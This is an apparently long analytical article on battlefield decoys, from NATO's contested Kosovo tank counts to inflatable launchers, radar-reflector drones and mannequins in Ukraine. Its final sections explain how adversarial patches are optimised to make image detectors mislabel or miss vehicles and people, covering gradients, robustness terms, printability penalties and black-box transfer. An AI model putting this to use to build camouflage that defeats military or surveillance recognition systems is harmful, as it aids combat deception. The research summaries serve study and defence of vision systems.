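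The draft came from the Munitions Effectiveness Assessment Team. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, had sent its roughly 30 specialists to find out how well the weapons had worked, for instance whether fuses had gone off properly. They searched on foot and by helicopter, and reached the sites between four weeks and three months after the attacks. The draft's figure of 14 tanks leaves out 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. NATO's figure of 93 includes such guns, so the comparable number of wrecks is 26.

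NATO's September count began with 1,955 pilot reports of hits on mobile targets. Analysts accepted a report as a successful strike if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or a witness. General John Corley, who led the work, described a case with unusually good evidence. Satellite images and cockpit video showed a tank at the spot, and later film from a U-2 spy plane showed it damaged. Investigators on the ground found oil and shrapnel in a crater, and marks where something heavy had been dragged to the road.

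A successful strike was not necessarily a destroyed vehicle. Cohen and Shelton state that the count gives no information about how badly each target was damaged. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, breaks down the 181 reports of strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

| Result of the investigation | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Wreck found at the site | 26 |
| Hit supported by other sources, but no wreck found | 67 |
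| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Not possible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Most of the dispute is about the 67 hits without wrecks. The Air Force says the Yugoslav army took its damaged vehicles away, as armies normally do. *True Blue* says the army used about a hundred heavy transporters and had until 20 June to leave. Haun's experience supports part of this, since a villager told him that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away vehicles his squadron had hit.

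Nardulli and colleagues doubt that the army removed many wrecks. They report that the survey team found no drag marks, which contradicts Corley's account. They also report that the army had few heavy transporters and would have been moving them under constant threat of attack. They suggest that some bombs missed by enough to leave a tank intact, and that others did damage that crews could repair on the spot.

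Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms-control agreement do not establish how many vehicles it lost. Its declared stock of tanks fell by only nine, from 1,025 in January 1999 to 1,016 in January 2000. But the survey team had found 14 wrecked tanks, so either the declarations were inaccurate or the army had replaced some of its losses. The figures for self-propelled guns are even harder to believe, because the declared stock fell by one although the team had found 12 wrecks.

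Estimates of how many tanks had been in Kosovo run from 300 to 400. Lambeth cites NATO observers who counted 220 leaving, while Fisk gives 250 for the first stage of the withdrawal alone. Subtracting the departures leaves between 50 and 180 tanks missing, depending on the figures used, which is too wide a range to be much help either.

The Air Force denied suppressing anything. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* replies that the draft contained raw data for the later NATO study, that the Army, Navy and congressional auditors all had access to it, and that Clark had shown some of its photographs at his press conference in September. Lambeth, writing for an Air Force research programme, also considers the charge of a cover-up overblown, but he calls the effort against ground forces essentially a failure. The US Army sponsored the more sceptical study by Nardulli and colleagues. Each service had a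 stake in the number of tanks hit, because it was evidence about whether aircraft could defeat an army without ground troops.

The 26 wrecks are the strongest evidence of destroyed tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO may have hit many of the other 67, but there is little evidence that it permanently disabled most of them.

### How many decoys NATO hit

In the official count, reported by Cohen and Shelton, investigators identified 25 strikes on decoys of all kinds, or about 1.3% of the pilots' 1,955 reports. Of the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, they identified nine, or 5%, as strikes on decoys. According to Thomas, Aviation Week reported 500 hits on decoys, 20 times the official total, and only 50 destroyed tanks. Thomas does not explain how the magazine obtained its numbers.

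There are good reasons to treat 25 as a minimum. Lambeth writes that Clark cut an early claim of 150 disabled tanks to 110 after determining that many of them had been decoys, which is hard to reconcile with a final count of nine decoy tanks. Little of a carton tank would remain after a bomb strike and several weeks of weather. In 2010, unexploded bombs made it unsafe for Haun to visit sites away from the main roads in the areas where the army had placed many of its decoys. Some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes on tanks may also have been strikes on dummies.

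NATO's method for confirming hits could count a decoy as a real target. Cockpit video counted as a second source, but it showed the target from the same height and angle that had deceived the pilot. Some dummies could be identified on the video because they collapsed at once, but a rusted tank on blocks would not have collapsed. Recognition software later trained on such footage could have classified decoys as working tanks.

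## Inflatable, wooden and radar decoys in Ukraine

Yugoslav troops built their dummies to fool pilots flying two or three miles up. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, drones have watched the front almost constantly, from much lower and often with heat cameras. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, thinks decoys matter more now because large equipment has become so hard to hide, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026).

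These decoys make harmless things look military, which is the opposite of making a weapon look civilian. The two are indirectly connected, because an enemy who has wasted missiles on dummies may dismiss a real launcher as another dummy.

### Building a decoy for each sensor

In January 2023 the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division worked with students in Georgia on a portable decoy of the Bradley armoured vehicle. *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (Knight, 2024) describes three teams, one for each of three common ways to identify such a vehicle: by sight, by heat and by radio transmissions. Such vehicles can also be identified by radar.

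Builders find a weapon's outline and colour the easiest features to copy. The Czech company Inflatech sells more than 30 types of life-size inflatable decoy. Its Leopard 2A4 tank weighs 44 kg, and two people can set it up in ten minutes, according to Fiorenza (2023), who saw it at an arms fair while reporting for the defence publisher Janes. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* recounts that Ukrainian volunteers made their first dummy of a Stugna anti-tank missile launcher from metal, wood and plastic drainage pipes. A Ukrainian firm turned a truck into a copy of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Someone involved in the project told the newspaper that only an expert could have identified the moving truck as a copy, by the sound of its gear changes.

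An unheated dummy looks wrong on a thermal camera because a tank that has been driving has a hot engine and warm wheels. Inflatech therefore supplies a heat generator, according to VOA's *Czech Company Sees Boom in Market for Fake Tanks, HIMARS* (2023). The Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises inflatable hangars that give off heat to make observers suspect there is equipment inside.

Fabric, wood and plastic reflect little radar, so the builder has to add metal. Inflatech's material contains metallic fibres, according to Kyiv Post.

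Launchers and command posts also transmit radio signals. *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence* (Safronov, 30 November 2026) describes an Estonian device that imitates these signals at frequencies from 30 MHz to 40 GHz. Its maker, Clarum Electronic Systems, says experienced Russian drone operators can recognise decoys that emit no radio signals. This is plausible, but Clarum has a commercial interest in the claim. An American device called MAGPIE records real transmissions and rebroadcasts them, and Knight reports that it can imitate the radio traffic of units from a company to a division.

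False radio traffic can deceive people. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes faking a call for help from a trench near Pokrovsk in January 2025, when his command post did not know who held it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. Maurin has since founded a company that develops decoys, so he too has a commercial interest in the subject.

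A decoy should also behave like the original. Some of Inflatech's inflatables ride on small radio-controlled tracked platforms. A French defence journal cited by Ukrainska Pravda recommends a mechanism that imitates an explosion and fire after a hit. Such a mechanism would have helped in Kosovo, where Haun concluded that a target was probably a decoy because it vanished on impact.

### The level of detail at which a copy fails

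Inflatech says its Leopard decoy has an optical "granularity" of 0.2 m, a thermal granularity of 0.6 m and an electronic granularity of 4 m. Fiorenza does not define the term. It probably means the size of the smallest detail the decoy reproduces, and "electronic" probably refers to radar. A real Leopard 2A4 measures about 9.7 by 3.7 m with its gun pointing forward. Dividing that area into squares of each size shows roughly how much detail the decoy contains.

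| Band | Smallest detail | Squares needed to cover the tank | What the copy can reproduce | What it probably loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 0.2 m | About 900 | Hull, turret and gun | Handles, cables, weld seams |
| Heat | 0.6 m | About 100 | A hot engine behind a cooler front | Separate warm wheels, exhaust grilles |
| Radar | 4 m | Two or three | The overall strength of the echo | The pattern of strong and weak echoes across the tank |

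A decoy fails when a sensor records finer detail than the decoy reproduces. If a drone's camera shows a tank as 25 pixels long, each pixel covers about 0.4 m, and an ordinary camera would not reveal errors of 0.2 m in the decoy. A heat camera with pixels of the same size might expose it, because the decoy's heat pattern is accurate only to 0.6 m. A radar with a resolution of one metre would divide the tank into about 36 squares, and the decoy could match little more than the total signal reflected from them.

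Inflatech also claims that the decoy looks real on camera from an RQ-20, a small American reconnaissance drone, at about 1,500 m. A drone with the same lens at 375 m would record details a quarter of the size. All these figures come from the company, and Fiorenza mentions no trial with recognition software.

### Missiles fired at dummy launchers

In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of HIMARS had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles after a few weeks in the field. Russian drones found the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The newspaper reviewed photographs of the copies, but the number of missiles came from one senior Ukrainian official, who spoke anonymously and had a motive to embarrass Russia.

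American officials also stood to benefit from the story, because Russia was announcing the destruction of HIMARS launchers almost weekly while the Pentagon maintained that all 16 it had supplied were accounted for. Decoys would explain the difference, but so would Russian exaggeration. The claim has since grown, with Ukrainska Pravda reporting that the 10 missiles arrived in the first week.

The evidence for the inflatable M270 of August 2024 is even weaker. Russia announced that its forces had followed an M270, a larger, tracked relative of HIMARS, after it fired a salvo in support of Ukraine's operations in the Kursk region. They lost sight of it, and a drone then found what seemed to be the same launcher among trees a few kilometres away. An Iskander-M ballistic missile destroyed it. The next day a Prague-based blogger called Praise the Steph identified the target as an Inflatech decoy.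 According to Army Recognition's *Czech-made M270 MLRS inflatable decoy from Inflatech tricks Russian strike forces* (2024), the drone footage apparently shows an inflatable rail above the cab. If the blogger is right, the Russians probably accepted a crude copy because they expected a launcher nearby.

A month earlier, Russia had published video of an Iskander strike on what it said were two Patriot air-defence launchers and a radar near the port of Yuzhne. The commander of Ukraine's air force replied that the missile had hit decoys. Each government benefits from its own account of such strikes, whether or not the target was real. NATO could send investigators to the bombed sites in Kosovo after the war. Until someone neutral can examine the wrecks in Ukraine, a denial from either government is weak evidence.

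### Drones that carry a radar reflector

A decoy drone has to imitate much less than a dummy tank does. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that carries explosives, and sends unarmed drones along with it. Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says in *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 Associated Press investigation, that each drone is "just a point on the radar" to the defenders, with a speed, direction and altitude. A decoy that flies like a Shahed and returns an echo of similar strength will therefore look like one on radar.

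Russia's two main decoy drones are the Gerbera, made of plywood and foam, and the wooden Parodiya. These materials return a weak radar echo, so the builders add a Luneburg lens to strengthen it. CAPSS (2025), an Indian research institute, describes the lens in some Gerberas as a 3D-printed sphere wrapped in foil. UNITED24 Media, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, reports that the Parodiya uses a lens to imitate a Shahed.

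A Luneburg lens is a ball whose material bends radar waves more strongly the closer it is to the centre. Waves arriving from one direction meet at a point on the far side, where a metal coating reflects them, and the ball sends them back towards the radar in a narrow beam. The strength of an echo is measured by its radar cross-section, which is roughly the cross-sectional area of a large metal ball that would return the same echo. For an ideal lens of radius *r* and a radar of wavelength λ, it is 4π³*r*⁴/λ². For a plain metal ball of the same size, it is about π*r*². If the radius and the wavelength are both 10 cm, these come to 1.24 m² for the lens and 0.03 m² for the metal ball, so an ideal lens returns an echo about 40 times as strong, though homemade lenses will return weaker echoes than an ideal one.

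A radar reflector can sit inside a plastic drone, since radar waves pass through plastic. *Ukraine Decoy UAV* describes a Ukrainian decoy that is little more than a plastic pipe with wings, a small motor and a reflector in the tail. Russia also hung reflectors from balloons in early 2023, apparently without success. A balloon drifts with the wind, so its speed alone can reveal that it is a decoy.

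The evidence for these drones is better than for the dummy launchers because Ukraine has recovered and photographed wreckage with the lenses inside. Their numbers are less certain. An anonymous person familiar with Russian drone production and a Ukrainian electronics expert told the Associated Press that decoys made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine in late 2024.

A drone recognised as a Gerbera may still be dangerous. Ukrainian intelligence says that some can carry a warhead or locate air defences, according to Perepechko's *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts*. Some Gerans, the armed Russian-built version of the Shahed, carry an air-to-air missile for use against helicopters and interceptor drones. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that others were flying with imitation missiles within four months of the first real one. Iskander-M missiles release decoys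 in flight that emit heat and radio signals (Gluck, 2022, *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine*). UNITED24 Media (2026) covered the unveiling of Ukraine's own decoy drone, SPECTR, whose makers say they can adjust its radar signature.

### What a decoy costs the enemy

A simple measure of the exchange is the price of the weapon divided by the price of the decoy it was used on. A ratio above 1 means the attacker spent more on the weapon than the defender spent on the decoy.

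| Decoy | Price of decoy | Weapon spent on it | Price of weapon | Weapon price ÷ decoy price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made Stugna | $26–104 | Artillery shells | $20,000 | About 190–770 |
| Inflatable M270 | $10,000–100,000 | One Iskander-M | $3 million | 30–300 |
| Gerbera | $10,000 | One Western interceptor missile | $500,000 (assumed) | 50 |
| Gerbera | $10,000 | One Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.25 |

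Some of these prices are rough. The $20,000 figure comes from a soldier's remark in a video, and the range for the M270 covers all of Inflatech's products. Maurin says Western interceptors cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. The Washington Post gives no price for the wooden HIMARS, but ten Kalibrs would have cost $10 million to $65 million by the estimates Ukrainska Pravda quotes.

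The ratio also applies only to decoys that draw fire, and many will rot in a field or burst first. If a decoy costs *D*, the weapon costs *W* and the chance that the decoy draws a shot is *p*, the decoy pays for itself when *p* is greater than *D*/*W*. Inflatables that cost $100,000 each break even against $3 million missiles if one in 30 draws a shot. Inflatech's chief executive, Vojtech Fresser, argues that his customers win economically if the enemy's weapon costs four or perhaps 20 times as much as the decoy. At four times the price, a quarter of the decoys must draw a shot for the customer to break even.

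A $10,000 inflatable decoy costs more than the $1,000 drone that might destroy it, although it may still spare a real launcher. Russia has found cheaper decoys, including Chinese inflatable aircraft that cost only a few hundred dollars, according to Militarnyi's account of an investigation by The Telegraph. The investigation also found that Russia imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of goods from China under the customs code that covers such decoys, but the code also includes sports and camping equipment, so the figure does not show how many decoys Russia bought.

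Ukraine's air defences cannot ignore a drone just because it might be a decoy. Even if half the drones in a swarm are harmless, a defender should shoot at one whenever the expected damage from an armed drone is more than twice the cost of the shot. For a $2,500 interceptor, that threshold is $5,000, which the expected damage almost always exceeds over a city. For a $500,000 missile, it is $1 million. Decoy drones therefore do harm by using up interceptors, and the effective answer so far has been to build cheaper interceptors.

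### Mannequins beside the road

In early November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of Russian mannequins in military clothing at roadside positions in occupied Ukraine. The mannequins imitate mobile fire teams, the small crews that shoot down drones along supply routes. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), the channel called them "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. A day later, Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026), written for the broadcaster TVP World, repeated this explanation with a picture from the same channel, so the two reports are not independent.

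No Russian source confirms that the mannequins were meant to fool software. War on the Rocks describes Ukrainian mannequins that drew fire from human gunners in Russian tanks south of Kharkiv in the first weeks of the war. The Russian mannequins could also draw fire from human drone pilots, or lead them to choose another road.

Even so, Exilenova+ may have guessed correctly. A detector that has learned the human outline may well label a dressed mannequin as a soldier, and if the drone attacks without human approval, nobody will notice that the figure never moves. An unheated mannequin should be much less convincing on a thermal camera. Maurin, who wants armies to aim decoys at automated classifiers, concedes that he is proposing that they would affect such software and has not observed it.

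### How dummies cast doubt on real launchers

Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, told Ukrainska Pravda that Ukraine might one day advise its partners on protecting one real HIMARS with three dummies. If the four look identical and an enemy drone is equally likely to find any of them, there is a one in four chance that the one it finds is real.

A better sensor raises that chance. Suppose it labels 50% of real launchers as real, but only 10% of dummies. A "real" label is then five times as likely for a real launcher as for a dummy, so it raises the odds that the launcher is real from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of 5/8, or 62.5%.

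If the same calculation is done for 400 sightings, 100 are real launchers and 300 are dummies. The sensor classifies 50 real launchers and 30 dummies as real, so 62.5% of the objects it accepts are real, as before. It rejects the other 320 objects, including 50 real launchers. An attacker who trusts the sensor will waste fewer missiles but will also leave half of the real launchers alone.

The attacker could instead fire at everything. If each missile costs $3 million and never misses, and 25% of the objects he fires at are real launchers, he needs four missiles on average for each real launcher, or $12 million. If 62.5% are real, he needs 1.6 missiles, or $4.8 million. As the defender adds dummies, the attacker quickly needs a better sensor.

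| Dummies per real launcher | Chance that a sighting is real | After a sensor favours the real one five to one | Sensor advantage needed for 90% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83.3% | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 25% | 62.5% | 27 to 1 |
| 9 | 10% | 35.7% | 81 to 1 |

These figures are too favorable to the attacker, because armies leave dummies in view and hide the real weapons. If each of three dummies is five times as easy to find as the launcher, the odds that a sighting is real fall to 1 to 15, or about 6%. The five-to-one sensor then brings the chance back up to only 25%.

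Ukraine's 42nd Brigade filmed a dummy Kozerog launcher that its drone crews had found at a Russian position, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2 December 2026). The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said that the Russians place such dummies near well-hidden weapons. When the real weapon fires, Ukrainian crews search for the source and are likely to find the dummy first. In another case, the Russians made a wrecked tank look like the one that had been firing, while the working tank stood in a shelter nearby.

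The brigade can describe only the tricks it saw through, and publishing such footage also advertises its skill. Its account is therefore good evidence of what the Russians intended but weak evidence of how often they succeed. In both cases the Russians wanted the Ukrainians to overlook the real weapon, not to see it and dismiss it. None of the reports above documents a real launcher that survived because an attacker mistook it for a dummy. Such cases would rarely come to light, because the attacker would not know about the mistake.

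Doubt about whether a launcher is real can protect it even if nobody dismisses it as a decoy. Militarnyi reports that Russian decoys force Ukraine to make additional checks before it commits scarce precision weapons, and a mobile launcher can use that time to leave. But someone who has made decoys for Ukraine's army since 2022 told Ukrainska Pravda that using them carelessly does harm, because the enemy begins to scout more thoroughly instead of firing at whatever it finds.

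Recognition software could automatically dismiss real launchers as decoys. If its designers add a "decoy" label and train it on photographs of captured inflatables, a crew could fix a false seam or a sagging ral to a real launcher so that the software misclassifies it. The decoy label would protect the launcher much as a civilian label would, but with less legal risk. The law of armed conflict gives dummies no protection, so imitating one is not perfidy.

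## How an adversarial patch is computed

A crew that fixes a false seam to a launcher has to guess which details the enemy's software relies on. Engineers with a copy of that software's model can calculate them. They measure how much each part of an image affects the model's score, then design a pattern that changes the parts that affect it most. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines as a natural-looking input made by slightly altering a real one so that the model gives the wrong output.

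### A classifier with four inputs

Suppose a simple classifier uses only the brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), of four strips across a truck's roof, ordered from front to back. Training has given each strip a weight. The classifier multiplies each brightness by its weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "military truck" and a total below zero means "civilian truck".

| Strip | Weight | Brightness before | Contribution before | Brightness after | Contribution after |
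|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| 3 | +2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | 0.6 | | −0.4 |

The untouched truck has a total of 0.6. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns this into a confidence score of 0.65 for "military truck", which leaves 0.35 for "civilian truck".

Strip 2 has the largest weight, so changing it affects the total most. Brightening it by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.4. The deceiver brightens the strips with negative weights and darkens those with positive weights, each by 0.1. This lowers the total by 0.1 × (3 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 1.0, and the classifier now labels the vehicle a civilian truck with a score of 0.60. Repainting only strips 1 and 2 would have been enough, because that brings the total to −0.1. Changing all four strips by 0.2 raises the civilian score to just over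 0.80, which would meet even a strict threshold.

A person would see an ordinary army truck in four slightly different greys. The new shades don't resemble anything civilian, but they work because the classifier uses only four weights that happened to separate its training images and doesn't represent what a civilian truck is.

The direction of each change matters as much as its size. Brightening all four strips by 0.1 has no effect, because the weights add up to zero. Of the 16 ways to brighten or darken each strip by 0.1, only two produce the civilian label, so a careless repainting would probably fail.

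### From four inputs to thousands

Real images have far more inputs. A truck measuring 25 by 10 pixels has 250 pixels with three colour values each, or 750 inputs. Suppose each input has a weight of plus or minus 2.5, the average size in the toy classifier. An ordinary digital camera records brightness in steps of about 0.004. Changing every input by one step in the right direction moves the total by 750 × 2.5 × 0.004 = 7.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.3.

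In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that this adding up of small changes is the main reason image models are easy to mislead. They tested the idea on a classifier of the same simple kind, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most harmed the classifier's performance raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People could still read the digits, and the added pattern had no recognisable connection with either one.

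A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. The attacker instead uses the gradient, a list of how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel changed very slightly. He changes every pixel a little in the direction the gradient indicates, calculates a new gradient for the altered image, and repeats. After each step, he moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the permitted limit. This method is called projected gradient descent. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes it as the standard method in practice.

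Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this weakness in deep networks before Goodfellow proposed his explanation. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a label of their choice, and got a network to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". A digit classifier still got 51% of images right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right after much smaller, calculated changes. Researchers have since offered other explanations, but the calculation works whichever is correct.

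### From a stored image to a patch

These early methods altered every pixel of one stored image. An army that wants to protect a truck can change the truck but not the enemy's image files, and it doesn't know what will be in the background.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a single printed sticker that works in many scenes. Their search looks for the patch *p* that maximises

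average of log P(*y* | A(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)).

Here *y* is the label the attacker wants, such as "civilian truck" for a patch on a military truck, *x* is a background image, *l* is the patch's position in it, and *t* is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. A pastes the patch into the image, and P is the model's confidence score for the chosen label. At every step, the computer draws new backgrounds, positions and transformations, and adjusts the patch, but not the model, to raise the average.

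The logarithm steers the search towards patches that work from every direction. Suppose one patch gets civilian scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 from three directions, while another gets 0.6 from all three. The first has a slightly higher average score, 0.62 against 0.60, but a drone circling the truck would expose it from the third direction. Its average logarithm is lower, −1.07 against −0.51, so the search selects the second patch.

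In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with a score of 97%. When they put their sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with a score of 99%. As a control, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into other images, but this was much less effective than using the computed patches.

The demonstration used a classifier, which must give the whole image one label. It chose "toaster" because the sticker affected the score more than the banana did. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the image. A similar patch on a truck might therefore add a civilian object to the drone's screen without removing the military one. To relabel the truck, the search has to use the detector's score for the box around the truck.

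To hide an object, the search minimises a detection score instead. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch about 40 cm square that a person could hold in front of the body. They ran a YOLOv2 detector on street photographs, pasted the patch into the middle of each box it drew around a person, and ran the detector again on the altered photographs. They then adjusted the patch to lower the remaining scores. They tested three versions of the score and a control patch of random noise, counting how many people the detector still reported at a threshold of 0.4.

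| Patch | People still reported |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 78% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score times the objectness score | 39% |
| Computed to lower the objectness score | 26% |

The 100% figure is guaranteed because the test used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. The result for the noise patch shows that covering part of a person alone accounts for 13 points of the loss.

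Patches designed to lower the "person" score did little better than noise and tended to switch people to another label. One of these patches looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues note that this patch is less likely to work on a model that has no "teddy bear" label. The same limit applies to a patch meant to change a target's label to "civilian truck" if the detector's only label is "vehicle".

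### Distance, light and ink

A pattern that works on a stored image may fail when printed and filmed. In the four-strip example, a distant camera no longer separates neighbouring strips, so it records strips 1 and 2 both at the average of their two brightnesses, and does the same with strips 3 and 4.

| Roof | Brightness of the strips | Total close up | Total from far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 (military) | 0.1 (military) |
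| Pattern computed for the close view | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | −0.4 (civilian) | 0.1 (military) |
| Pattern computed for both views | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.6 (civilian) | −0.1 (civilian) |

The first pattern disappears at long range because each darker strip lies next to a brighter one and the two changes cancel. The second pattern changes only the inner strips, by 0.2. It remains visible after blurring because it makes the front half of the roof brighter overall and the back half darker.

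*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which means including the expected views in the calculation. Brown's patch used a version of it. The attacker chooses a range of conditions, samples from it at random at every step, and adjusts the pattern to improve its average result. Athalye and colleagues applied this to solid objects. They simulated a toy turtle from every side, in brighter and dimmer light, with camera noise and errors in the printed colours, and searched for a surface pattern that a classifier would label "rifle". They then printed the turtle in 3D and took 100 photographs while moving around it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in two. A baseball designed to pass as an espresso did so in 59 photographs.

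When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, it often labeled it something similar, such as a revolver or a holster. If this holds for vehicles, a pattern that fails to get a truck labeled "civilian truck" may still get it labeled "bus" or "van", which would protect it just as well.

The method offers no guarantee outside the range of conditions that the attacker chose, and a wider range generally requires a more visible pattern. In the turtle simulation, the longest camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest, but a descending drone's distance from the patch can change by far more. Detectors also resize each image before they analyse it, which can blur a pattern that the camera recorded sharply. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes this resizing in its model of the attack.

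Printers and paints cannot reproduce every colour that a computer can calculate. Thys and colleagues therefore added a penalty for unprintable colours. For each pixel it measures the distance to the nearest printable colour, and it adds up these distances over the whole patch. A second penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is zero for a patch of one flat colour and very high for a fine chequerboard, so it steers the search away from detail that would blur into grey. The complete search minimises

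α × (unprintable colour) + β × (total variation) + (highest objectness score),

where α and β set how much each penalty counts. Athalye and colleagues handled ink differently. Their printer's colour errors varied from one print to the next, so they treated them as one more random condition.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern using both simulated conditions and photographs of a real road sign. They restricted the pattern to a few areas of the sign, because an attacker cannot control the background. They then applied it to a stop sign as black and white stickers, arranged to pass as graffiti. A classifier they trained themselves labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test, and in 84.8% of sampled frames filmed from a moving car.

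These rates count the label with the highest score, however low that score was. If a label had to score at least 0.5 to count, the published scores would give the false label in only 11 of the 15 positions, and if it had to score at least 0.8, they would give it in none. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each picture to the sign by hand. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), other researchers soon found that the stickers did not fool standard detectors, which have to locate the sign themselves, although an improved version did work on a detector.

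### Without a copy of the enemy's model

The road-sign attacks were all white-box, meaning that Eykholt and colleagues had the complete model and could calculate its gradient. An army will rarely have the enemy's software, so it usually faces black-box conditions. Yan and Yin distinguish three black-box methods. The attacker can submit images and read the model's scores, submit images and read only the final label, or compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one.

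If the four-strip classifier returned its total score for any image, five queries would be enough to work out all its weights, one with the untouched roof and one after changing each strip. Real models take many more queries. *IAP* (2025), a method for making patches that people hardly notice, prepares its black-box version on a substitute model and then needs up to 12,000 queries to the real one. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) belongs to a line of research that computes patches for detectors from their scores alone. These methods suit an online service that accepts queries from anyone. A truck's crew can't submit thousands of images to an enemy drone unless their army has captured a working one.

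A pattern that deceives one classifier may not transfer to another. Suppose the enemy uses a second four-strip classifier with learned weights of +2, +1, −3 and +1. This classifier gives the untouched truck a total of 0.1 and correctly labels it military. The pattern that deceived the first classifier raises this total to 0.4, making the truck look more military to the second.

Patterns can transfer between models because models that learn from similar images tend to learn similar weights. Szegedy and colleagues measured this transfer between two digit-recognition networks that differed only in size. Examples computed for the larger network caused errors in 20.3% of cases on the smaller one, while those computed for the smaller network caused errors in 6.6% of cases on the larger. Random noise stronger than either set of computed changes caused no errors.

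Brown and colleagues computed one patch against four models at once to make it more likely to work on others, then tested it on a fifth. A printed patch worked to some extent on a commercial recognition app, but only if it filled a significant part of the picture. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may have weakened it. Thys and colleagues' patches did not work well on detectors whose design was completely different from that of the detector used to compute them.

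The largest comparison here, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), tested 60 detectors of faked faces and videos in all 3,540 possible pairings of a substitute with a target. Transfer was more likely when the two shared a basic network design or training data, but which mattered more depended on the attack method. Even when attacks computed on one substitute rarely fooled a target, attacks computed on another could expose a weakness.

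If an army tests a patch for hiding a truck on its own substitute models, good results are only weak evidence that the patch will fool an enemy model trained on secret drone footage. The enemy cannot be sure its model will resist the patch either, because many military developers start from the same public networks, and keeping the details secret does not make those networks harder to deceive.

### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 add

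A pattern optimised for its average performance over many views can still fail from a few of them, and these tend to be the same views whatever the pattern. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and trains more often on the difficult ones. A combination that scores 2 points higher is used about 7.4 times as often. The method also builds its simulation from photographs of the real object, and separates the object's surface colour from the light falling on it to allow changes in lighting. On simulated cars, training more often on difficult views lowered the average precision of six detectors only from 0.097 to 0.068, so the rest of the method accounts for most of the effect.

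Video is another problem, because a drone may need to detect the target in only one frame. If a pattern hides a truck in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the truck has only a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten frames in a row. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) computes clothing patterns on simulated people who walk past a high camera, and rewards patterns that make the detector miss a person for many consecutive frames. In tests with real clothing, the detector's average score for a person fell from 84% to 39%. A system set to report low-scoring detections would still report many of these people.

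Some methods attack several stages of a detector at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a patch that lowers the confidence score, moves the bounding box out of position, and disrupts the removal of duplicate boxes. This helps hide an object but could interfere with making the detector assign it a different class, which requires a stable box.

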